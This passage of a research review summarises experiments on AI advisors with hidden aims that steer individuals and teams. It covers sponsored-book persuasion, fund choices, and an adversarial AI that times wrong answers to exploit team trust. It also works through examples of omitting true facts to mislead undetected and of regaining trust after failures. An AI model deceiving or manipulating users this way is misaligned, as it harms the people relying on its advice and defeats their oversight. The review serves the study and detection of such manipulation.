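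|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Share of the divided facts that members mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Teams that followed the AI's recommendation | not applicable | 79% | 41% |

Alex both recommended a candidate and shared facts, so this experiment mixes the effects of advice and information. The information seems to have mattered, since 18 of the 22 teams that got the complete list of facts from Alex chose correctly, compared with one of the six that didn't get it. However, teams decided what to ask, so those that requested the full list may have been more careful in other ways.

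Teams were less willing to follow Alex when it had only some of the facts, and they trusted it slightly less. Zercher and colleagues think this is because no human member could confirm the facts only Alex had. This caution kept many teams from following its wrong recommendation, but it didn't help them find the best candidate. All eight teams that chose the best candidate with this version of Alex had a member who had preferred that candidate from the start.

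Members can check what an AI tells them against what they know, but they may not notice what it leaves out. Suppose Alex held all 40 facts but was serving one of the weaker candidates. It could make that candidate look better than the best one by omitting three of the best candidate's strengths and four of the weaker candidate's weaknesses. The weaker candidate would then appear to have four strengths and two weaknesses, while the best candidate would appear to have four strengths and three weaknesses. Every fact Alex gave would be true. It could also choose to omit facts that were each known to only one member, so the group would discover an omission only if that member remembered the fact and mentioned it.

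### How much of the talk the AI takes

AI facilitators can produce text much faster than people can type. In the charity experiments, all but one of the AI facilitators wrote more words than the three humans combined:

| Facilitator | Words from the three humans | Words from the AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini, spotting problems | 132 | 120 | 48% |
| Gemini, summarising | 128 | 186 | 59% |
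| Claude 4.5 Haiku, short instructions | 122 | 226 | 65% |
| Gemini, short instructions | 116 | 539 | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, short instructions | 100 | 579 | 85% |

The models wrote this much even though their instructions told them to speak rarely. In the second experiment, which included discussions without a facilitator for comparison, the AI reduced the humans' messages only from 15 to 14 per discussion. Alsobay and colleagues found no significant reduction. People also didn't seem to object to long messages, since participants in the first charity experiment liked Claude 4.5 Haiku least, although it wrote the least.

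An AI's share of the words doesn't measure its influence, but a talkative AI may change how people treat one another. Much research on "human-AI teams" can't address this because many of the teams consist of one person and one AI, as *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) points out.

*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nia Nixon and colleagues compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. In an 18-minute text chat, each team discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue. The AI, a version of Gemini with a fixed personality, talked the most but added the least new information. The students who worked with it responded less to one another and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

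As Graffius points out, the teams with an AI also had one fewer human, which could change how people interact. The researchers did not vary how much the AI talked, so they can't show that its dominance caused the students' feelings. The experiment also had no strong measure of decision quality. But if members do respond less to one another, they may catch fewer of an AI's mistakes or biases, since catching them often depends on one member explaining to the others why the AI is wrong.

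Other research suggests that an AI can reduce talk among teammates. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), the AI communicated more often and for longer than its human teammates, but all-human teams communicated more overall. *AI's Social Forcefield* (2024) reports that people also reuse an AI's words and phrases, and that this continues to affect how they coordinate after the AI has gone.

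Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, so the effects might fade or grow as people get used to the AI. *Out of sync* (2026) followed people who worked with an AI teammate for five weeks and found that they could rate the AI as unhelpful while their view of the team's collaboration improved. A team's satisfaction with its collaboration is therefore a poor guide to what the AI contributes.

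### Persona and prominence

In the experiment with AI panels described earlier, giving AI advisors human names and faces did not significantly change how often people followed them. How an AI behaves towards its teammates may matter more. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 905 people in groups of three, some of which secretly included one or two AIs. The AIs had ordinary names such as Kevin and either encouraged their teammates and sought consensus (supportive) or questioned and disagreed with them (contrarian). The groups talked by text for ten minutes about a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing.

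Contrarian AIs reduced the quality of the discussion, as rated by outsiders, and psychological safety (the feeling that one can speak openly without being punished). Supportive AIs improved discussion quality and did not affect psychological safety. Participants were poor at telling which teammates were AIs, and the effects remained after Yan and colleagues controlled for this ability. The researchers revealed the AIs only at the end, so the experiment didn't test whether disclosing them earlier would have weakened the effects.

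These results are about the discussion rather than the resulting choice, and 266 of the participants were the only human in their group. Still, they suggest that a manipulative AI could use a persona to challenge members who opposed its aim, making them less willing to speak, and to encourage those who supported it.

An AI's place in the interface also affects how people handle its contributions. For *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a voice agent that could join video calls and subtly try to persuade people. Eighteen pairs used it in three arrangements. In the first, the agent sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak at any time. In the second, it sat to one side and spoke only when invited. In the third, it was absent from the call, and each person could consult it only in a private room.

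When the agent was in the shared space, the pairs cooperated more and examined its contributions more critically, but they also felt social pressure to engage with it, which gave it more chances to influence them. When they consulted it privately, each person could decide which of its ideas to bring back to the discussion. But they also used it to strengthen their own case against their partner, and they did not notice it persuading them because it seemed to confirm what they already thought.

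With only 18 pairs, the study is better evidence of how this influence works than of how strong it is. Private consultation would also make selective information harder to detect. If each member of the road committee consulted the AI alone, it could give each one different true facts about the contractors, and they would find out only by comparing its answers.

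## How far deliberately manipulative AI advisors have moved individual users

The AI facilitators and teammates described so far changed some group decisions without having an aim hidden from the user. Other experiments gave an AI a hidden aim. Nearly all put one person in a private chat with one AI, so their results are about individuals.

A manipulative advisor can differ from an honest one by pushing harder for an option, making false statements, choosing which true facts to mention, or hiding its aim. If the road committee's AI favours one contractor, it could argue for that contractor at length, invent a safety record, leave out the late deliveries, or hide whom it is working for. Most experiments change several of these at once, so they rarely show which one caused an effect.

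### Steering people toward worse options

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three hypothetical decisions each. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one option that suited the needs described and three that the researchers designed to be harmful, such as a product with signs of being an online scam. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

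The neutral version of the AI had instructions to serve the user. The manipulative version had a hidden incentive to steer the user toward one of the harmful options. The strategy-equipped version had the same incentive plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

| | Neutral AI | Manipulative AI | Strategy-equipped AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
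| Purchases: preferred the best option at the end | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: preferred the best option at the end | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

Some of the switches were from one harmful option to another, so the share of people who ended up preferring the best option measures harm more clearly. For purchases, the manipulative AI cut that share by about two thirds.

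Part of the harm was the loss of good advice. On a ten-point scale, users' average rating of the best product rose by 1.0 point after they talked to the neutral AI and fell by 0.6 after they talked to the manipulative one. Comparing the manipulative AI with no advisor would probably have shown a much smaller difference than this 1.6 points.

The neutral AI wasn't trying to sell anything, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a harmful aim from the effect of pushing harder. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) had the AI push in both cases. Participants put part of an experimental income into an index fund and chose between a provider with a lower charge per purchase and one with a lower management fee. Which provider paid more depended on the amount invested, not on how the market performed.

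The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot running GPT-5 mini to promote either the better or the worse of two providers. The model could identify the better one, choosing it in 99 percent of tests when asked neutrally. Of 300 people without advice, 63.7 percent chose the better provider. Among 600 people who used the chatbot, the figure was 87.2 percent when it promoted the better provider and 34.4 percent when it promoted the worse one.

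The difference between those last two figures, 53 points, is the closest individual equivalent to a group shift in these experiments. The AI tried to persuade people in both cases, and only the option it promoted differed. A comparison with people who had no advice gives only 29 points because it leaves out the benefit of good advice.

Human advisors influenced participants less than the AI did. In another part of the experiment, human advisors without financial training earned £2.50 if an investor chose the provider they were promoting. The share of investors choosing the better provider was 80.1 percent when advisors promoted it and 48.8 percent when they promoted the other, a difference of 31 points. In a smaller test with professional financial advisors, the gap between human and AI advice was narrower but didn't disappear.

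### Selling sponsored books

An advisor with a hidden aim may not make its users measurably worse off. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no worse than the others on average.

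Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest used one of four versions of a chatbot, running on one of five leading models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. One version also listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The other three had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
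|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The rise from 22.4 to 61.2 percent reflects both a new interface and persuasion. The interface seems to account for little of it, since results for the neutral chatbot and the search page did not differ significantly. Persuasion added 34 points. About 47 percent of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book chose a sponsored one, a following rate of 0.47. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences among the five models.

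This is good evidence that a persuasive AI can redirect choices, but not that doing so causes harm. When offered a dollar instead of their book, participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else.

### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

If an AI with a hidden aim sways people by ordinary argument, removing manipulative tactics from its messages won't protect them. Akbulut and colleagues' study of harmful manipulation tested this most directly. Across nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India gave their view on a real public policy, divided money between two invented investment funds, or compared two invented health supplements. They then talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns and answered again.

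The AI always had a covert goal of moving the person toward one side. One version was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read cards that favoured one side instead of using an AI. The table shows how many people who began on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale.

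| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a covert goal and manipulative tactics | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| AI with a covert goal only | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| One-sided cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |

The two versions of the AI had the same goal, so the difference in their results isolates the effect of the tactics. That difference was about 3 points in policy and finance, which could easily be chance. Yet in the policy conversations, the instructions raised the share of the AI's messages that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 percent.

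In finance, the tactics did have a detectable effect on people who already leaned toward the AI's side. With the tactics, 49 percent of them moved at least half the remaining distance toward that side, compared with 42 percent without.

The difference was larger in health, at 14 points. But in health, participants also rated the version without manipulative instructions as less knowledgeable and less helpful, so it may have had less influence because it was a poor conversation partner. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in health safeguards made its answers more repetitive.

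Some tactics may backfire. In the policy conversations, people changed their views less often when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison with them shows how much more persuasive a conversation was than a short biased text, but it can't measure harm. No participant talked to an AI that was simply trying to help them decide, so the study can't show how far manipulation moved people compared with honest advice.

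Sabour and colleagues likewise found that a manipulative AI given a list of tactics caused no more harmful switches than one without the list. They conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway users. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the AI without the list also knew the user's personality traits and was told to consider the vulnerabilities that went with them.

### False statements and selective evidence

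Manipulation doesn't seem to require lies, which are the easiest part of it to check for. In the book experiment, fabrications were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books, though embellishment was 43 points more common.

The AI's treatment of the non-sponsored books may have mattered more than its praise for the sponsored ones. It added caveats and warnings to the non-sponsored books or described them flatly and briefly. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the AI did this more, and the link was stronger than for any form of praise. But nearly every sponsored description contained superlatives, so the analysis had few descriptions without them for comparison. The researchers also didn't control which tactics the AI used, so they can't show that unequal treatment caused the choices.

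In the choice between funds, an advisor could mislead people using only true statements. Each provider had one fee that was lower than its rival's. An AI promoting the worse provider could stress that provider's lower fee and say little about its higher one, leaving the user to calculate the combined cost.

*The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), an initial study presented at a workshop of the ICML machine learning conference, tested a combination of false and selective evidence. The researchers used an AI that retrieves documents and bases its answers on them. They planted corrupted sources among the documents and instructed the AI to reframe what it retrieved. The decisions were artificial and had known correct answers. Manipulation lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, and that of AI agents deciding on people's behalf by up to 28. The design doesn't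 separate the effect of the corrupted sources from that of the reframing.

An AI's framing can influence users even when nobody intends it to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* found that AI summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in about a quarter of cases. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the reviews said they would buy the product in 52 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for those who read the summaries. Researchers who compare a manipulative AI with no AI at all could mistake an accidental shift like this for the effect of the AI's hidden aim.

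### Concealing the aim

The labelled version of the book experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of concealment. The chatbot was just as persuasive, but participants knew it would promote some books and could see which ones, so by the definition used here it was an open persuader rather than a manipulative advisor.

The labels and warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, from 61.2 to 55.5 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. If the 5.7-point estimate is right, concealment accounts for about a sixth of the 34 points that persuasion added. Salvi and colleagues recruited the two sets of participants a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable than one within a single experiment.

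The researchers suggest that the labels failed because people noticed the label on a sponsored book but didn't take it into account when judging what the chatbot said to persuade them. The chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Participants may also have reasoned that a sponsored book could suit them as well as any other, which was true in this experiment.

That last explanation doesn't fit the fund experiment, where the wrong choice always cost money. Greubel and colleagues told another 600 investors that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which provider they chose. This made no significant difference. When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35.2 percent chose the better one, compared with 34.4 percent among investors who knew of no such interest. However, the investors weren't told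 which choice would earn the bonus, so they had reason to be suspicious but couldn't tell which way to correct.

An AI that actively hides its aim, rather than just not disclosing it, has to change what it writes. When the book chatbot had instructions to conceal its intent, it treated the books more evenly, and its effect compared with the neutral chatbot fell from 34 points to 14, a much larger drop than the labels caused.

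### Whether users notice

Salvi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which. The detection score in the table is the average share of the products they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no bias. Most people scored zero, because only 22.3 percent of those who used the persuasive chatbot reported bias, and only 14.6 percent of those who used the one that hid its intent. Those who reported bias usually named the right products.

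Suspicion was also a weak sign of covert persuasion. The scores imply that about 10 percent of people suspected the chatbot that gave neutral descriptions, compared with 14.6 percent for the one that was covertly persuading them. Some suspicion of the neutral chatbot was justified, because it listed sponsored books first.

Even after disclosure, only 60 percent of participants who had used the manipulated system in the experiment by Choi and colleagues recognised this, and 30 percent of those who had not used it wrongly thought they had. At those rates, if one conversation in twenty were manipulative, only about one suspicion in ten would be correct. Recognising manipulation also doesn't undo its effect, and people given new evidence corrected their initial decisions 40 percent of the time.

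Some participants in Sabour and colleagues' study mentioned hidden motives in open comments, though they weren't asked about them. For purchases, 13.2 percent of participants with the manipulative AI did so, as did 28.9 percent with the strategy-equipped AI and none with the neutral AI. For emotional problems, the figure was below 10 percent for all three. More participants may have been suspicious, since people can suspect an AI without saying so. Most participants called even the manipulative versions helpful.

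Participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues rated how balanced and objective the AI had been. The average ratings were between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 in policy and finance, although the AI had argued for one side throughout. They were about 2.5 in health, where the AI was also less persuasive.

A committee has more chances than an individual to notice that an AI advisor is biased. If each of three members independently had a 14.6 percent chance of reporting the bias, at least one would do so 38 percent of the time. But if each also had a 10 percent chance of wrongly suspecting a harmless AI, at least one would do so 27 percent of the time. The other members would then have to decide whether to believe the one who objects.

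### Stakes, preferences and time

Many participants had little to lose. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary purchases, and participants may have followed the AI more readily than they would have with their own money. The fund experiment paid people according to their choice and still found a large effect, so the effect isn't limited to hypothetical choices. But the stakes were tiny. Under the payment rule, choosing the worse provider cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average, out of typical earnings of £4.46, and for some investments it cost almost nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the effect would persist when a mistake is expensive.

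In their finance experiments, Akbulut and colleagues also let participants keep a small bonus or invest it, and participants believed the choice was real. About 61 percent of those who had talked to the AI invested some of it, compared with 52 percent of those who had read the cards. Participants invested in whatever strategy they had just chosen, so the result shows that those who talked to the AI were more willing to back their decision, but not that the AI had steered it.

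Weak preferences are a more serious problem. Nobody has a long-held opinion about an unbranded fitness tracker or an invented fund. Even in the book experiment, about two thirds of participants took the dollar instead of a book, although the books' average price was $7.40. They evidently didn't care much about their choice, so equal rates of keeping the book are weak evidence that persuasion created conviction.

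The policy experiments are the best test of whether a manipulative AI can move people who already hold views, because they used real political questions. The AI with a covert goal still changed more minds than the cards did, by 14 to 18 points. For the invented funds, the gap was 27 to 30 points. The smaller gap fits the idea that people with existing views are harder to move, although the cards may also have been more persuasive on some topics than on others. The measure also counts someone who moved from 49 to 51 on the scale as having changed sides.

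Sabour and colleagues also required ten turns of conversation and paid a bonus to the tenth of participants with the best dialogues and the most timely work. In ordinary life, people can close the chat. The fund experiment found a large effect while requiring only one message, so long compulsory conversations aren't necessary, but its participants still couldn't ignore the advisor entirely.

All these experiments involved a single session, with a median length of 11 minutes for the books and 14 for the funds. Over time, users might learn from bad outcomes, or they might come to trust an advisor and find its later advice more persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books had been sponsored and let people choose again between the book and the dollar, the share keeping the book after persuasion fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.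 Most people therefore kept their choice even after learning how the AI had influenced it.

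## How a team's trust in a hidden adversary changes over repeated decisions

A team that consults the same AI every week can see how its advice turns out and rely on the AI less when that advice fails. This should limit a manipulative advisor, because it loses influence over the next decision each time the team notices a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, call this a self-limiting loop, though their results come from simulations, not from people. The limit only works if people find out that the advice was wrong and lose trust quickly enough.

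### After an AI makes a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's tendency to use an algorithm less after seeing it err. A common explanation was that people expect a machine to be perfect, so its errors are memorable. Most early experiments covered a single decision, so they couldn't show whether trust came back.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed 87 people in Britain through ten forecasts of a river's water level. Some thought their advice came from an algorithm and the others thought it came from a human expert, but both groups received the same numbers. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30 percent of their starting tokens. The other nine pieces were good. After each forecast, participants learned the true level.

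The error did not reduce the weight of advice any more for the algorithm than for the expert. Between the second forecast and the tenth, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert's. The difference is large, but the statistical support is weak (p below 0.10, or below 0.05 after adjusting for participants' initial expectations). The screen also showed the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants had reason to treat the first miss as a fluke. A team that sees a low average error for its AI could forgive a deliberate error in the same way.

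One of the four experiments with individuals in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human advisors. In it, 263 people each discussed five reasoning questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the right answer after each one. The researchers told the advisors which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, some advisors were always right and others were right half the time. The table shows how often people followed each kind of advisor.

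| | First question | Fifth question, after four right answers | Fifth question, after two right and two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advisor | 83% | 90% | 55% |
| Human advisor | 50% | 51% | 45% |

People followed the AI readily before it had any record, so four right answers could make them only slightly more likely to follow it, while two wrong ones made them much less likely to. Their willingness to follow human advisors changed much less in either direction, perhaps because those advisors often explained even correct answers badly. After a mixed record, the AI lost more influence than a human did, as algorithm aversion would suggest, but people still followed it at least as often as the human.

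Feedback doesn't always remove the AI's initial advantage. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants still rated an AI about 0.6 points more accurate than a human who was about equally accurate, even after feedback on 16 sets of problems.

### A model of how trust changes

Guo and Yang (2020) based the trust model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* on three findings from earlier research. Trust at any moment depends heavily on trust just before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles as experience accumulates. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) calls these properties continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation.

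The model describes trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. The first number grows with each success a person observes, and the second grows with each failure. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, start both numbers at 1:

trust ~ Beta(1 + s × successes, 1 + f × failures)

Here s and f are the person's sensitivities to success and failure. Mean trust is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

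mean trust = (1 + s × successes) / (2 + s × successes + f × failures)

If both sensitivities are 1 and a committee member has seen the AI succeed eight times and fail twice, mean trust is 9/12, or 0.75. Three more failures reduce it to 9/15, or 0.60. The table shows what happens if the member is twice as sensitive to failure, or has seen ten times as many results.

| Record | Sensitivity to failure | Mean trust | After three more failures |
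|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 8 successes, 2 failures | 2 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 80 successes, 20 failures | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

With the longer record, three failures barely lower trust. This is sensible if the AI's reliability never changes, which Guo and Yang assume. But an AI that starts to deceive a team after a hundred honest decisions breaks that assumption, and a person who updates trust in this way will be slow to notice.

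A person with a shorter memory would react faster. Someone who counted only the last five results, three of them failures, would have a mean trust of 3/7, or 0.43. The same person would forget all three failures after five more successes, so an adversary could win back trust by behaving well for a while.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones that looked for threats. Participants reported their trust after every trial. Given occasional reports from each person, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. Most people reacted more strongly to failures than to successes. But some people's trust swung up and down in ways the model didn't predict, and four people reported almost no trust throughout. A team could include all of these types, so its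 members may disagree about how much to trust the AI after seeing identical results.

### Twenty-five teams and an adversary

In a team, an AI's influence also depends on how much the members trust one another, so an AI that has become less reliable can keep much of its influence if its teammates are not very reliable either. Musaffar and colleagues extended the model by calculating each member's trust in every teammate, in the AI and in themselves, then scaling these figures to add up to 1. Suppose the AI has eight successes and two failures, and each of three members has been right four times out of ten. The members' mean trust in each person is 5/12, or about 0.42, and the AI's share is 0.75 / (0.75 + 3 × 0.42), or 37.5 percent. If the AI then fails three times and trust in the members stays the same, its share falls only to 32 percent.

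Musaffar and colleagues then tested what an adversary could do to real teams. Seventy-five university students played 25 rounds of trivia in person, in teams of three. In each round, the team chose a difficulty level and the members answered a question privately. They then saw the AI's answer, discussed the question by text, and assigned "influence points" to one another and to the AI. The team scored the points it had assigned to whoever was right, so it did best by judging correctly whom to trust. After each round, the members saw the correct answer and their score.

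For the first ten rounds, the AI was honest and had a fixed accuracy of 75 percent. For the other fifteen, without the members' knowledge, it tried to lower their score. It weighed the immediate damage from a wrong answer against the influence it would lose later. One version of the adversary predicted the members' trust with the Beta model, and the other used a small neural network trained on data from earlier games.

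Teams scored lower on average with either version than in the honest rounds. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams that faced the neural network version (p below 0.01), but not for the 12 that faced the Beta version (p = 0.12). With so few teams, that doesn't show the Beta version was harmless. The two versions also differed significantly from each other (p below 0.05), which is better evidence that the neural network version did more damage.

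The Beta version may have done worse because it predicted how members would divide their points less accurately than an assumption that everyone got an equal share. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Learning to Lie* describes the psychological model more favorably, as not far behind the neural network.

Teams assigned fewer points to the AI's answers as its failures accumulated. The decline was clear with the neural network version and weak with the Beta version. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust an unreliable AI, but only after it has done significant harm. The points teams gave to their best and worst members' answers hardly changed over the same period, so team members did not learn much about one another.

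The points are an imperfect measure of distrust. Musaffar and colleagues counted all the points given to the AI's answer, including points assigned to members who had also chosen it. If the AI gives more wrong answers and members recognise some of them as wrong, this total will fall even if nobody's opinion of the AI has changed.

Teams also gave the AI more points on harder questions. In a chat log from the fourth round, two members had answered Berkshire, while the third member and the AI had answered Hertfordshire. One of the members who had answered Berkshire then leaned towards Hertfordshire, and said this was only because of the AI. The AI had been right in all three earlier rounds, so deferring to it was reasonable at that stage, but the same habit would make the team easier to mislead on hard questions once the AI became adversarial.

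### Whether strategy caused the damage

The experiment doesn't establish that the AI harmed the teams by choosing its moments cleverly, because it compared each team's later rounds only with its own first ten. No team played 25 rounds without an adversary, so nobody knows how scores would have changed in that case. Teams might have got tired and scored less, or learned whom to trust and scored more.

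Harder questions are an unlikely explanation. Teams chose hard questions 47 percent of the time in the honest rounds and 49 percent in the adversarial ones. Based on the accuracy figures for each difficulty level, players were right about 42 percent of the time before the change and 45 percent after it. However, these figures cover only 375 rounds, which is the number that 15 teams would play, not 25.

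A more serious gap is that no team worked with an AI that was merely inaccurate. Suppose that members are right 40 percent of the time, always give the AI 37.5 percent of the points, and assign points without regard to the question. With an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, they will score an average of 0.375 × 75 + 0.625 × 40, or 53 percent of the available points. If the AI's accuracy then drops to 40 percent, with its errors falling at random, they will score 40 percent, losing about a quarter of their score even though the AI has no strategy or hidden aim.

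In this example, the team would also score 40 percent without any AI, so the whole loss comes from no longer having a good advisor. Comparing results with the honest rounds, as Musaffar and colleagues did, can't distinguish this kind of loss from damage that leaves a team worse off than working alone.

An inaccurate AI can do that second kind of damage too. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), individuals tried to tell truth from lies with an AI's help. When they didn't know how accurate the AI was, those with a low- or medium-quality AI tended to be less accurate than they had been on their own. They relied on the AI less when they knew its accuracy, and avoided that drop in their own.

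The difference between the two adversaries is more informative because both operated in the same fifteen rounds, so tiredness and practice should have affected both sets of teams about equally. But the neural network version could have done more damage by giving more wrong answers, by timing them better, or both.

Musaffar and colleagues also had four language models from 2024 and early 2025 assign the points, using the teams' chat logs and records. The instructions warned the models that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, but all four still scored significantly lower in the adversarial rounds. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since nobody can score in a round where every answer is wrong.

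To measure how much of the harm comes from the adversary's strategy, researchers would have to randomly assign some teams to an AI that gives as many wrong answers as the adversary, but at random times. They could measure the total harm by adding teams whose AI is honest throughout. Until someone runs that experiment, the result shows only that a team can do worse after its AI turns against it, even with feedback after every round.

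### When nobody learns the right answer

The trivia teams learned the correct answer within minutes. In the Beta model, a failure reduces trust only once someone observes it, so without feedback a team would keep trusting an adversary indefinitely because of its good early record. People might still notice warning signs in an AI's reasoning, such as a contradiction or a claim they know to be false.

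Jones and colleagues tested this in their first three experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants followed the AI on the fifth question.

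| | AI right on all four | AI right on two | AI wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of own answer and right, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure of own answer and right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce people's reliance on the AI. The difference between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. With feedback, people relied on the bad advisor much less, but those who were unsure of their own answer still followed it 61 percent of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of these unsure people would have switched by chance. People who were sure of their answer followed it 21 percent of the time, which is not significantly above chance either.

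People without feedback resisted some of the false claims. On the first four questions of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, they followed it 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But rejecting a claim didn't make them more sceptical of the next one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

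These participants were students who worked alone and earned nothing extra for being right. A group has more chances to catch an error, but it shouldn't count on its specialist to do so, because people in these experiments who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it.

Most real decisions produce feedback, but only after a delay. Suppose the road committee awards a contract every three months, and poor work takes three years to show. If the AI starts to favour a bad contractor, the committee will award twelve contracts before it sees the first result. Under the Beta model with equal sensitivities, that result will lower the committee's mean trust from 0.75 to 0.69.

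The results may also be hard to interpret. A road can crack because of a harsh winter, and the committee never finds out how the rejected contractor would have done. Suppose the favoured contractor does acceptable work on 70 percent of its contracts, and the better one would have managed 80 percent. The committee will count most of the AI's manipulated recommendations as successes. Even if it knew to expect 80 percent, it would need more than a hundred results to have a good chance of detecting the shortfall.

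Feedback tells people that an advisor was wrong, but not why. After the first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the AI had made honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Participants whose AI got all four early questions wrong rated the two explanations almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although every wrong answer was deliberate. A committee that mistakes manipulation for carelessness may trust the AI slightly less on every question, when it should ask who gains from the errors.

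## Estimating how far a manipulative advisor could shift a group's decision

Hardly any experiments have directly measured how far a manipulative advisor can shift a group's decision, so for now an estimate has to start from how much weight people give to advice and how groups combine their members' views.

### Decisions about a number

Suppose that all the members of a committee hear the same advice and give it the same weight, w, however far it is from their own answers. They don't discuss it, and the committee averages their final answers. If the AI adds a hidden bias of b points to its honest answer, every member's final answer moves by w × b, and so does the average:

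group shift = w × b

In the road budget example, the AI added 15 points and the members gave its advice a weight of 0.4, so the group's decision shifted by 6 points.

The size of the group doesn't appear in the formula because the AI pushes every member in the same direction, and averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias. Averaging does reduce the members' separate errors, since some are too high and others too low. Suppose each member is typically off by 10 points before hearing the advice, then gives the advice a weight of 0.36. In each member's final answer, 6.4 points of the original error remain. Averaging reduces this to 3.7 points in a committee of three and to 0.6 in a committee of 100, while a 10-point bias in the advice shifts the group's answer by 3.6 points in both.

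If the members give the advice different weights, the average weight determines the shift. If only one of n equal members sees the advice, the shift is w × b / n, which is 1.2 points for a committee of three when w is 0.36 and b is 10 points.

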